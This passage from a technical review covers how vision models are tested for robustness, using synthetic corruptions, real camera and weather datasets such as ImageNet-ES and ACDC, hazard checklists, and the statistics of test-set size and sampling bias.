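where $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. With $\beta=0.02$ per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. ImageNet-C's fog is a cloud pattern that ignores distance, so a pedestrian at the kerb can fade as much as a building at the end of the street.

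The true depths of Spring's test scenes are not public, so Oei and colleagues estimated them with MS-RAFT+, one of the optical-flow methods they tested. This could slightly favour MS-RAFT+ in fog, rain and snow.

Their robustness measure is the difference between a method's output on the clean image $I$ and on its damaged copy $I^c$:

$$R^c=M\big[f(I),f(I^c)\big],$$

where $M$ is an error measure such as the average difference in pixels. A low value means stable output, not correct output. Oei and colleagues point out that a method that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust. RAFT-3D, a scene-flow method, shows the problem in practice. Damage changed one of its disparity estimates by only 0.14 pixels on average, but that estimate was already wrong by 8.08 pixels on clean images. For this reason the team publishes robustness alongside accuracy on Spring.

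The stereo results depend heavily on the type of damage. The table gives the average change in disparity, in pixels, for the networks RAFT-Stereo and LEAStereo.

| Damage | RAFT-Stereo | LEAStereo |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Fog | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 20.4 | 80.9 |
| Rain | 79.4 | 22.1 |
| Average of all 20 corruptions | 16.6 | 21.9 |

RAFT-Stereo has a better average over the corruptions than LEAStereo, but LEAStereo is far more stable in rain. Similarly, in optical flow, FlowNet2 ranks eighth of nine methods by average but third by median. It resists noise well, but rain changes its estimates by 64 pixels and snow by 40, which greatly raises its average. Oei and colleagues publish the results for each corruption, so users can check the ones that apply to them.

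Each corruption has only one severity, to limit computation. The team adjusted the severities until most corrupted images were about equally similar to the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. They allowed a much lower similarity for noise because the measure reacts more strongly to noise than to blur.

### Gradual changes from an image generator

Filters can imitate falling snow, but they can't cover a parked car with it. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator for this in *CNS-Bench*. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained small add-ons to the generator that work like sliders. Increasing a slider's setting gradually adds snow, rain, fog, smog, dust or a sandstorm, or turns the picture into one of eight styles, such as a cartoon or a pencil sketch. The add-ons are inactive during the first quarter of generation, when the layout is set, so the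 object keeps roughly the same shape.

The slider makes it possible to find an image's failure point, the lowest setting $s$ at which a classifier $f$ no longer gives the right class $c$:

$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s: f(X(s))\ne c\}.$$

Failures increased gradually with the snow setting, but many classifiers failed abruptly when the cartoon-style setting reached around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that these classifiers may have switched to predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, these failures come partly from the label set, since a cartoon of a dog looks like a page from a comic book.

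The ranking of more than 40 classifiers often changed with severity, which a test at a single severity would not have shown. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer led a group of five designs at low severity but fell behind at high severity.

Dünkel and colleagues also report that VMamba, a newer type of network, was more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. Its average relative corruption error was 0.574, compared with 0.610 for DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, and 0.926 for the standard transformer. The gap in error between the two transformers is far larger than the gap between VMamba and DeiT3, so these results are better evidence for the importance of training than for any network design.

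At a high setting, an image generator can turn the object into something else, so CNS-Bench filtered its images using CLIP and DINOv2, two models that had not trained on ImageNet's labels. In a check against human labels, the filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class, along with 12% of the good ones. A generator may also change more than the tester intended. If its training photographs of snow mostly showed mountains, for example, adding snow could also change the background. The changes in CNS-Bench are therefore more realistic than those in ImageNet-C but less tightly controlled.

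Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes objects in bad weather. A classifier trained on OOD-CV's training images was about 95% accurate on the generated images up to a setting of 1.5 and less accurate at 2.0 and above. Even at the highest setting, 3.0, it did better than on the real bad-weather photographs. The team attributes the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as size and image quality. The generated weather may also be easier to see through.

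### Does artificial damage predict real failures?

Several studies suggest that robustness to artificial corruption predicts robustness to real image degradation, at least roughly. Oei and colleagues estimated the noise in KITTI's images and compared the accuracy of optical-flow methods on the noisiest 10% and on the rest. Methods that were robust to artificial noise were generally also robust to the noise in KITTI. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected, possibly because it had memorised KITTI images during training. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it covers only noise and a handful of methods. The noisiest images may also show different scenes from the rest, which could itself affect accuracy.

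Michaelis and colleagues tested whether adding repainted training images, a remedy for artificial corruption, also helps with real weather and darkness. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K and tested it in snow, where its AP fell from 27.8% to 23.6%. A version trained on daytime images fell from 30.0% to 21.5% at night. Adding the repainted images raised the scores to 24.2% in snow and 22.5% at night. These gains are small, but they recovered 14% and 12% of the lost AP, compared with 12% to 24% on the three corruption benchmarks. Rain barely affected the detector, probably because many images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads.

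Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They tested each model on artificially damaged Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The correlations between the two scores, across models, were:

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
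|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The team concluded from the first figure that artificial damage is a reliable proxy. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, uses such correlations to argue for testing with artificial damage rather than making the effort to collect real images. But the lower rows don't support using a corruption to predict the condition it is named after. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, and the brightness score explained only about 7% of the variation between models at night.

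The evidence against this comes mainly from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which found that effective robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This is consistent with the 0.759 reported by Agnihotri and colleagues, because they correlated raw scores. A generally better model tends to have higher raw scores on both tests, and effective robustness removes that shared advantage. Tests with artificial corruptions may therefore help to identify good models without identifying unusually robust ones.

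ImageNetV2's photographs contain no extra fog or noise, so a weak correlation there doesn't show that artificial noise fails to predict the effects of real noise. Results for recent models in *DINOv3* show a similar split between corrupted images and objects in unusual positions. DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text, on ImageNet-C (24.1 against 30.0, lower is better), but correctly classifies 66.4% of ObjectNet's images, compared with 78.6% for SigLIP 2.

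*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. In the ImageNet comparison, brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors for new datasets such as ImageNetV2, but models trained on these two corruptions gained little effective robustness on those datasets.

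### A test with camera tracking

Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, asked whether an engineer would choose the same system after testing on artificially damaged images as after testing in real bad weather. They studied simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which software works out a camera's path from its video while building a map of the surroundings. SLAM is a demanding test because an error in one frame can affect all later positions.

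The comparison covered three single-camera systems. ORB-SLAM2 tracks distinctive points and corrects its path when it recognises a place it has visited. DPVO tracks small image patches with a neural network but makes no such corrections. DROID-SLAM uses a neural network to match whole images and repeatedly adjusts the entire path.

The researchers made 115 damaged versions of one KITTI drive. Of these, 65 used simple image filters, such as noise, blur and brightness. Another 35 used effects that take account of the scene or the camera, including fog that depends on depth, rain and low light. The last 15 combined a change in contrast with fog, rain or brightness. To score a system, the researchers shift, rotate and rescale its estimated path to fit the true one as well as possible. The error is then

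$$\text{APE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i-\hat p_i\rVert^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the camera's true position at moment $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the estimated position after fitting.

ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 62 of 101 attempts on damaged video, and in none of the attempts with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow. DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned a path, but it was often more than 100 metres off when the damage depended on the scene or combined two effects. A robot can stop or switch to another sensor when tracking is lost, but it gets no such warning when the path is wrong. An average error over completed runs would leave out ORB-SLAM2's failures and count the more dangerous wrong paths as successes.

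The type of damage also affected which of the two neural systems performed better. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with simple filters. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 comparisons with the effects that take account of the scene or camera, and in 14 of 15 with combined damage. Thomas and colleagues then compared the combined damage with real drives from the 4Seasons dataset.

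| Artificial damage | Lower error, artificial | Real drive | Lower error, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.85 m |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that rain and fog effects can reveal weaknesses that also appear in real weather, while the lighting effect leads to the wrong choice of system. This conclusion is narrower than the one Agnihotri and Keuper reached the year before, but it still needs caution. Two matches out of three are weak evidence, because coin tosses would produce at least two matches half the time. The study has only one real drive per condition and one run per system, and the drives follow different routes. The better system already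 changed with the route on undamaged KITTI videos, so the reversal in the evening may have come from the route rather than the lighting. The winter morning is also only a loose match for fog.

More complex image corruptions did not always predict real-world results better. When the researchers changed only brightness or only contrast, DPVO had the lower error at every severity they tested, as it did on the real evening drive. Applying the two changes together reversed the result.

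Severity was not a reliable guide to difficulty either. As artificial rain grew from the lowest to the highest severity, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) measures damage in physical units, such as visibility in metres or rain in millimetres per hour, which are easier to compare with a weather forecast than "severity 3". To find the level at which a system fails, it repeatedly halves the interval between a level that works and one that doesn't. But if a system can fail in light rain and recover in heavier rain, there may be several such levels, and the search will find only one.

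### What software can't reproduce

Software can remove detail from an image, but it can't restore detail the camera never recorded. In one of KITTI's hardest scenes, a wall is so overexposed that it is plain white. Darkening the image in software turns the wall an even grey, whereas a camera with a shorter exposure would have recorded its texture. Turning day into night is even harder, because a filter that dims a street doesn't switch on the headlights or move the shadows. Oei and colleagues left out coloured and moving light because it would require rendering the scene again.

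Real faults also tend to occur together. At dusk, a camera may use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and amplify its signal, which increases noise. Oncoming headlights may saturate part of the same image. ImageNet-C tests each of its corruptions separately. Testing every pair at every combination of severities would take 2,625 damaged copies of the test set instead of 75, and most of those pairs would rarely occur. The tester would also need to know how strongly the faults are linked in a particular camera. Taking the pictures at dusk with that camera produces the right combination without a model of how the faults interact.

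## Tests with real cameras, lighting and weather

Software can only change a picture after a camera has taken it. To test what affects the picture as it is taken, researchers have photographed the same images under different lights and camera settings, and have driven through fog and snow with a camera running. The image degradation in these tests is real, but the scores also depend on how the researchers set up the shot. In one benchmark, print size affected accuracy more than the method the benchmark was built to evaluate.

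### From light to file

A camera lens focuses sharply at one distance, and objects much nearer or farther away look blurred. People who take photographs for the web usually focus on their subject, but a robot with a fixed-focus camera may get a blurred view of a bottle it is reaching for.

The next step is exposure. The amount of light $H$ that reaches each part of the sensor follows

$$H\propto\frac{L\,t}{N^2},$$

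where $L$ is the brightness of the scene, $t$ is the shutter time and $N$ is the aperture number, which is larger for a smaller lens opening. Image brightness also rises with the ISO value, the amplification of the sensor's signal. Different settings can give the same brightness but different pictures. A wide opening leaves less of the scene in focus, and a long shutter time blurs movement. With KITTI's focal length of about 700 pixels, a pedestrian crossing the road 10 metres away at 1.5 metres per second moves across the image at 105 pixels per second. The resulting blur is less than 2 pixels long at a shutter time of 1/60 of a second, and 26 pixels long at a quarter of a second.

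A high ISO value brightens the image without adding light, so it amplifies the noise too. Photons arrive at random, and if a pixel receives $n$ of them on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{n}$. The noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. A pixel saturates in very bright light and records the same white even if more light arrives.

The camera then processes the signal. Most sensors measure only one of three colours at each pixel, so the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also adjusts for the colour of the light, reduces noise and sharpens edges. These steps leave the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated, whereas ImageNet-C adds Gaussian noise to each pixel independently. Finally, JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller.

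A benchmark of finished photographs contains one result of capture and processing for each scene. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, point out that the sensor's signal limits what any later processing can achieve. People also tend to delete black or blurred pictures, so web collections probably contain few of the bad pictures that an unattended camera takes.

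### Photographing a screen

Baek, Park and colleagues built ImageNet-ES to vary the light and the camera settings. In a dark room with two ceiling lamps, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet images from 200 classes on a large screen and photographed each one with the lamps on and again with them off. For the 1,000 test images they used 27 manual settings, combining three ISO values (250 to 16,000), three shutter times (1/4 to 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5 to f/16). The brightest setting is about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, a far wider range than a photograph can record, so some pictures lost nearly all visible detail. The team also took five photographs of each image with automatic exposure in each lighting condition. The whole dataset has 202,000 photographs.

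| Model | Original images | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The team found the best settings by checking accuracy on the test photographs. A camera in use wouldn't have the correct answers, so it would probably do worse. The potential gain is still large. At its best setting, EfficientNet-B0 was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters.

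ResNet-50 was less accurate with automatic exposure than it was on average across manual settings, even though some of those settings ruined the picture. Baek, Park and colleagues explain that automatic exposure aims for pictures that look good to people, which may not suit a model. A glowing screen in a dark room is also an unusual subject for a camera. But automatic exposure did compensate for the lamps. Switching them on or off changed accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with up to 18 points with a fixed manual setting.

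Training on software distortions did not prepare ResNet-50 for these photographs. Two popular distortion methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the ordinary training images with photographs from the studio raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% and on ImageNet-C by less than a point. The training and test photographs came from the same screen and camera, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other cameras.

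Methods that flag unknown objects also had trouble with bad exposure. ViM, one of the newer methods, was better than softmax confidence at detecting objects outside the label set, but worse at detecting badly exposed pictures that the classifier got wrong. At settings where the classifier's accuracy was close to zero, ViM accepted many of its wrong answers. A robot with such a detector might correctly treat an unlisted animal as unknown but still act on a wrong reading of an overexposed sign.

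### Printed pictures and the Lens method

A screen produces its own light, so the lamps affect it less than they affect most objects. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test images on A4 plastic banners, which only reflect light. They photographed each banner in six lighting conditions, using the same 27 manual settings and five automatic-exposure shots in each. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

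The team used both datasets to test Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit a particular model. The camera photographs the scene with each candidate setting $s$, the model classifies every photograph $x_s$, and Lens keeps the photograph with the highest softmax confidence:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s}\ \max_k\ p_k(x_s).$$

Lens works without labels and doesn't change the model. It raised the average accuracy of 12 models from 59.8% with automatic exposure to 85.6% on the screen photographs, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints. The same models averaged 90.7% on the original images.

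Choosing a setting for each scene may not have caused the gain on the prints. Baek, Han and colleagues also looked for the single manual setting that worked best on average across all scenes and models. That setting gave 58.3% accuracy on the prints, only 1.5 points below Lens, so most of the improvement over automatic exposure was available without adapting to the scene. However, finding that setting required knowing the correct answers.

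Lens takes 2.41 seconds to capture all 27 photographs, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. A faster version uses only the 18 quickest settings and takes 0.16 seconds. On the prints, this version lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, from 34.6% to 25.1%, still well above the 13.1% with automatic exposure.

Baek, Han and colleagues name overconfidence as a weakness of their method, Lens. If a model classifies 26 photographs correctly with moderate confidence and one wrongly with high confidence, Lens returns the wrong answer.

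### The same prints in four new set-ups

*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Lens's advantage depended on how the original team took its photographs. Yuan and colleagues selected 20 of the 1,000 source images at random, reprinted them and photographed them in four set-ups with a different camera. They used five light levels, the same 27 manual settings and the same 12 models. The original paper doesn't fully explain how its team scaled the images for printing, so Yuan and colleagues worked from the published description and the sizes of the released pictures.

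In two set-ups, they printed the images at 600 pixels per inch, so a typical 500-pixel-wide image was only 2.1 cm wide. In the other two, they enlarged the images to 13 cm. They photographed each print size once with a wide view and once zoomed in. The table compares the results with those for the same 20 images in the released benchmark.

| Set-up | Width of a typical image in the photograph | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best single manual setting |
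|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 280 pixels | 28.43% | 49.03% | 51.46% |
| Small print, wide view | 310 pixels | 53.89% | 52.33% | 55.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 pixels | 60.94% | 59.50% | 60.50% |
| Large print, wide view | 1,920 pixels | 86.31% | 85.08% | 86.67% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5,180 pixels | 87.61% | 87.00% | 87.25% |

Print size had by far the largest effect. In the wide view, larger prints raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points. Zooming in added 7 points for the small prints and about 1 point for the large ones. When zoomed in, a small print covers more pixels in the photograph than the source image had, so a shortage of camera pixels can't be the main reason for its low score. More likely, the printing lost detail, because a printer has to combine several dots to mix one colour, and Yuan and colleagues saw more printing artefacts in the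 small prints. Much of the measured difficulty therefore came from the printing rather than from the light or exposure that the benchmark was meant to test.

The first two rows help explain the disagreement about Lens. The pictures are about the same size in both, and Lens and the best manual setting each score almost the same in both (49.03% and 52.33% for Lens). But automatic exposure scores 25 points lower in the released benchmark. Lens's large advantage there seems to come from unusually poor automatic exposure, which the new set-ups did not reproduce.

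Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible causes, none of which they tested: worse prints or focus, the part of the scene the camera used to measure the light, the lighting, and the camera itself. If the camera measured a large white page around a small print, for example, it could have made the print too dark. But their own small prints were also on white pages and did not have this problem, so this explanation works only if the two cameras measure light differently.

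With only 20 source images, each one counts for 5 percentage points of a model's accuracy. Automatic exposure led Lens by only 0.6 to 1.6 points on average, which is too little to show that automatic exposure is better. The results are good evidence only that Lens lost its 20-point lead in these set-ups. The effect of Lens also varied between models. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 13 points on small prints in the wide view, but lowered DINOv2-g's in all four set-ups.

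In a pilot study without prints, the team photographed four scale models (a dog, a frog and two cars) under three lighting conditions with 288 manual settings. Accuracy averaged 62.50% with automatic exposure and 51.39% with Lens. Each classifier was tested on only 12 combinations of object and light, so the gap averages between one and two photographs per classifier. Lens also chose from 288 candidates instead of 27, which gave it more chances to select a confident mistake.

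Yuan and colleagues still see potential in exposure control, because choosing the best setting for each object, light and model would have scored 97.92% in the pilot. This measure is lenient, since it counts a success if the model classifies any of the 288 photographs correctly. The study accepted any dog breed for the dog, and 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a model that guessed at random on every photograph would almost certainly name a dog at least once.

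Printing and photographing images is slow, but software may help researchers choose which ones to test this way. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked images by how much trouble a classifier had with software-corrupted versions of them. Across 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% of images included 67% of the failures on the milder screen photographs and 45% of those on the milder prints. Ranking by confidence on the uncorrupted image found 58% and 36%, and a random 20% of images would include about 20%. The photographs came from ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES-Diverse, so some of the failures on prints may be due to the printing.

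### Driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) covers wet and snow-covered roads, which studio tests can't include. Its 4,006 images were selected from video recorded over several days of driving in Switzerland, with about a thousand each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The researchers also drove each route in clear daytime weather and used satellite positions to match every image to a clear one of the same place. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, contrasts ACDC with sets such as RainCityscapes, in which software adds rain to clear images.

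The task is to assign every pixel to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The score is the pixel-level intersection over union for each class, averaged over the classes. The table compares two networks, DeepLabv2 and the newer HRNet. The Cityscapes score for DeepLabv2 comes from the supplement by Sakaridis and colleagues.

| Network and training data | Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
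| DeepLabv2, trained on Cityscapes | 65.1% | 33.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 40.2% |
| HRNet, trained on Cityscapes | 80.4% | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| DeepLabv2, trained on ACDC | – | 54.5% | 45.3% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HRNet, trained on ACDC | – | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

After training on Cityscapes, HRNet lost 60 points at night, 45 in snow, 42 in fog and 36 in rain. It beat DeepLabv2 by 15 points on Cityscapes but did worse than DeepLabv2 at night and in snow, so a buyer choosing between them by Cityscapes score would have picked the worse network for those conditions.

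Training on ACDC recovered most of the accuracy HRNet had lost, so the images usually contain enough information for the task. A version trained on both datasets scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, nearly matching versions trained on each dataset alone. Night remained the hardest condition.

The weather did not cause all of these losses, because ACDC also has different roads and a different camera from Cityscapes. DeepLabv3+, a third network, scored 25.0% at night after training on Cityscapes and 40.7% after training only on ACDC's daytime fog images. The second version was trained without night images, so much of its advantage may come from familiarity with Swiss roads and the camera. The team also changed the camera's position, mounting it in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind the glass in fog, rain and snow.

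According to *BTSeg* (2023), a paper on adapting models to bad weather, ACDC originally had labels only for the bad-weather images. Researchers could use the matched clear images for training but could not score a model on them, so they had no baseline from the same streets to separate the effect of weather from that of place.

Adverse conditions affect some classes more than others. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition, the score for people was 53.5% in fog and between 67% and 78% in the other three conditions. They suggest that fog reduces the contrast of distant people, who already cover few pixels. Roads and pavements scored lowest in snow, which makes them look alike.

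A small number of labelled images helped more than adaptation without labels. The team tested eight methods that use unlabelled images to adapt a DeepLabv2 model from Cityscapes to ACDC. The unadapted model scored 38.0% over all conditions. Six of the methods scored lower than that, and the best reached 45.7%. Training with 100 labelled ACDC images gave 47.1%.

ACDC's scores describe performance in severe weather, because the team kept only the parts of each drive with intense fog, rain or snow. Each drive also had only one kind of adversity, so the dataset has no combinations such as rain at night. *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) introduced a newer test set, ACG, that includes such combinations. According to *BTSeg*, ACG has 121 images with fog, 225 with rain, 276 with snow and 300 taken at night. The images come from four older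 datasets, so differences between its conditions may partly be differences between cameras and countries.

### Labelling what people cannot see

Annotators can't reliably label a kerb under snow or a wall in the dark. Sakaridis and colleagues report that BDD100K's annotators labelled bad-weather images the same way as clear ones, which led to errors in the ground truth. ACDC's annotators first labelled only the pixels they were sure of, then used the matching clear image and the original video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. This took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset.

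A clear image of the same street shows where the kerb is, but not where a pedestrian was standing on the foggy day, so annotators had to rely on the video for people and moving cars. They left any pixel that was still unclear without a label, and such pixels don't count towards the score. This excludes any pedestrian whom nobody could make out even in the video, just as VOC excludes "difficult" objects.

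The dataset also marks every pixel whose label changed between the two stages as "invalid", which means a person could not identify it from the image alone. A second score uses these marks to reward models that give invalid pixels low confidence. The model outputs a confidence for each pixel, and the scorer treats any pixel below a threshold as predicted invalid. A correct prediction of invalidity counts in the model's favour, and an incorrect one counts against it. The final score averages the results over many thresholds.

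DeepLabv3+ scored lower in this test with its softmax confidence (67.8%) than with full confidence assigned to every pixel (70.0%). Perfect identification of the invalid pixels would have raised the score to 73.3%. The potential gain was largest at night, when detecting unreliable parts of the image matters most for driving.

### Choosing test images from a list of hazards

CV-HAZOP, which Oliver Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, is a checklist for finding test conditions less obvious than fog, rain, snow and darkness. It adapts the hazard and operability study, a technique from chemical engineering in which safety engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if there were no flow, or more or less than intended. CV-HAZOP applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the light sources, the air, the objects and the camera. "More" light could mean an overexposed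 wall, and "less" transparent air could mean fog or smoke.

Developers can use the list to plan a new test set or to look for gaps in an old one. In KITTI's stereo benchmark, for example, they would find that tunnels and windows are missing.

WildDash, a driving benchmark from the same group, applied the idea in 2018. It includes dashboard-camera images from many countries, selected to cover hazards such as blur, overexposure, lens distortion and a dirty windscreen. It records how severe each hazard is, so a model's scores can be compared on images with and without that hazard. It also includes images on which a model should decline to answer.

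Selecting test images by hazard includes rare problems that a random sample of ordinary driving would probably miss. But it does not show how often each problem occurs, and the list of hazards cannot include those that nobody has thought of. Comparing images with and without a hazard is also less controlled than corrupting images in software, because the scenes differ in other ways.

Finding enough suitable images is difficult too. Sakaridis and colleagues count 226 labelled images of adverse conditions in WildDash, of which 10 show fog, 13 night, 13 rain and 26 snow. If a system handled all ten foggy images correctly, its failure rate in similar fog could still be as high as 26%.

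### The cost of covering every combination

That figure comes from a short calculation. If a system fails on a share $p$ of images, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

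For ten images, $p$ is 26%. For 300 images it is about 1%.

A developer might want that assurance for every combination of conditions. Six factors, such as light, weather, distance, surface, speed and camera exposure, with five levels each, make $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations. At 300 images each, the test would need about 4.7 million images, and the system would have to get all of them right. Labelling them at ACDC's rate of 3.3 hours per image would take more than 15 million hours.

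Even this would give 95% confidence only for each combination separately. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% for every combination, about 5% of them, or nearly 800, would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the developer would need about 1,260 images per combination, or 20 million in total.

Testing pairs of conditions takes far fewer images. With six factors at five levels each, a well-chosen set of 25 combinations includes every pair of levels, such as night with snow or fog with high speed. At 300 images per combination, this takes 7,500 images. However, each pair appears with only one choice of the other four factors, so a failure that occurs only when night, snow and a reflective surface are combined could go unnoticed.

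A developer can also test 300 images drawn at random from actual use, instead of bounding the failure rate separately for each combination of camera, lighting and weather. If the system makes no errors, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 1%, but the test provides little information about a combination that appears in only one image in a thousand.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the application. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists limits from industrial safety standards. For safety parts that operate only occasionally, the strictest level allows one failure in 10,000 uses. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 perfect results per combination. For road vehicles, the paper cites a limit of one failure in 100 million hours of driving. Demonstrating that would take 300 million hours without a failure.

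### Can a test set represent the world?

These calculations assume that the test images are a random sample from the conditions being tested. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this is seldom true and that no amount of data can make up for a non-random sample. Developers usually choose classes or conditions, decide how many images of each they want, and take whatever a search engine or photographer provides. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it can give wrong results even when the quotas are right. ACDC, for example, has about a thousand images for each of four conditions, but the images within each condition were not randomly selected.

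To calculate the possible error, Goldman and Tsotsos consider all $N$ images that a system could ever receive. Its true accuracy over these is $\bar p$, and its accuracy on a test set of $n$ of them is $\hat p$. The expected squared error is

$$E\big[(\hat p-\bar p)^2\big]=E[\rho^2]\cdot\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\cdot\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. In a random sample, $E[\rho^2]$ is $1/(N-1)$, so the error shrinks as the test set grows. If the collectors tend to pick easy images, $\rho$ is higher. Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the test set alone, because it also depends on how the model does on the images left out. In the worst case $\rho^2$ grows in step with $n$, and even a large test set gives no useful limit on the error.

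Goldman and Tsotsos illustrate this with a test set that contains half of all possible images and has a $\rho^2$ of 0.01. The typical error is then up to 5 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that a developer has to test at least half of all possible images to get within 5 points of the true accuracy, which is infeasible when there may be $10^{20}$ of them.

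This last step goes too far. By their own formula for the largest possible correlation, $\rho^2$ can't exceed $n/(N-n)$, so it can reach 0.01 only if the test set contains about 1% of all possible images. For a billion images out of $10^{20}$, it is at most about $10^{-11}$. The error of a realistic test set could therefore be large or small, and the example doesn't show which. They are still right on the more basic point that more images of the same kind don't correct a bias.

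A test set can also underestimate a model's accuracy in deployment, although Goldman and Tsotsos write that test sets typically overestimate it. The images in ACDC were deliberately chosen for intense weather and complex scenes, so a model may well do better on an ordinary rainy drive than on ACDC.

Weighting the accuracy in each condition by how often that condition occurs in use can correct some of the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos object that the images within each condition must also be representative, and that reliable figures on how often conditions occur are rarely available. Images that could never have entered the collection are a further problem.

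Random sampling is feasible in some places. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year and test a model on them. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the result is a sound estimate of how the model will perform at that hospital, though not at others. The same approach would work for a fixed camera in a warehouse. Random sampling is much harder for a car that its owner may drive anywhere.

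Goldman and Tsotsos also limit their argument to uses in which a developer has to show that the failure rate is below some threshold. The argument doesn't apply to finding failures, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one foggy photograph can fail in fog, however the tester got the photograph. ACDC and WildDash are well suited to finding such failures, though they can't be used to measure how rare failures are.

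For safety-critical systems, Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. This can reveal that the model uses a bad cue, such as the water around a ship, but they do not explain how it would produce a failure rate to compare with a safety limit. Examiners would also have to choose which images to test, and could easily miss a bad cue that matters only in conditions they left out.

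## Tests on robots and in robot simulators

"Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?", the 2012 paper that introduced the KITTI benchmark, noted that robots rarely used visual recognition. Many robots now use camera images to decide how to move. Each movement affects what the camera records next, so one mistake can change every later image. Benchmarks of photographs can't measure the effects of such mistakes, because their images stay the same whatever a model answers.

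### What changes when a robot carries the camera

Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, describe computer vision as turning images into information and robot vision as turning images into actions. They argue that vision models do worse on robots than their published scores suggest mainly because a robot has to cope with many new settings, including unknown objects, while a benchmark score summarises results on one fixed collection of images.

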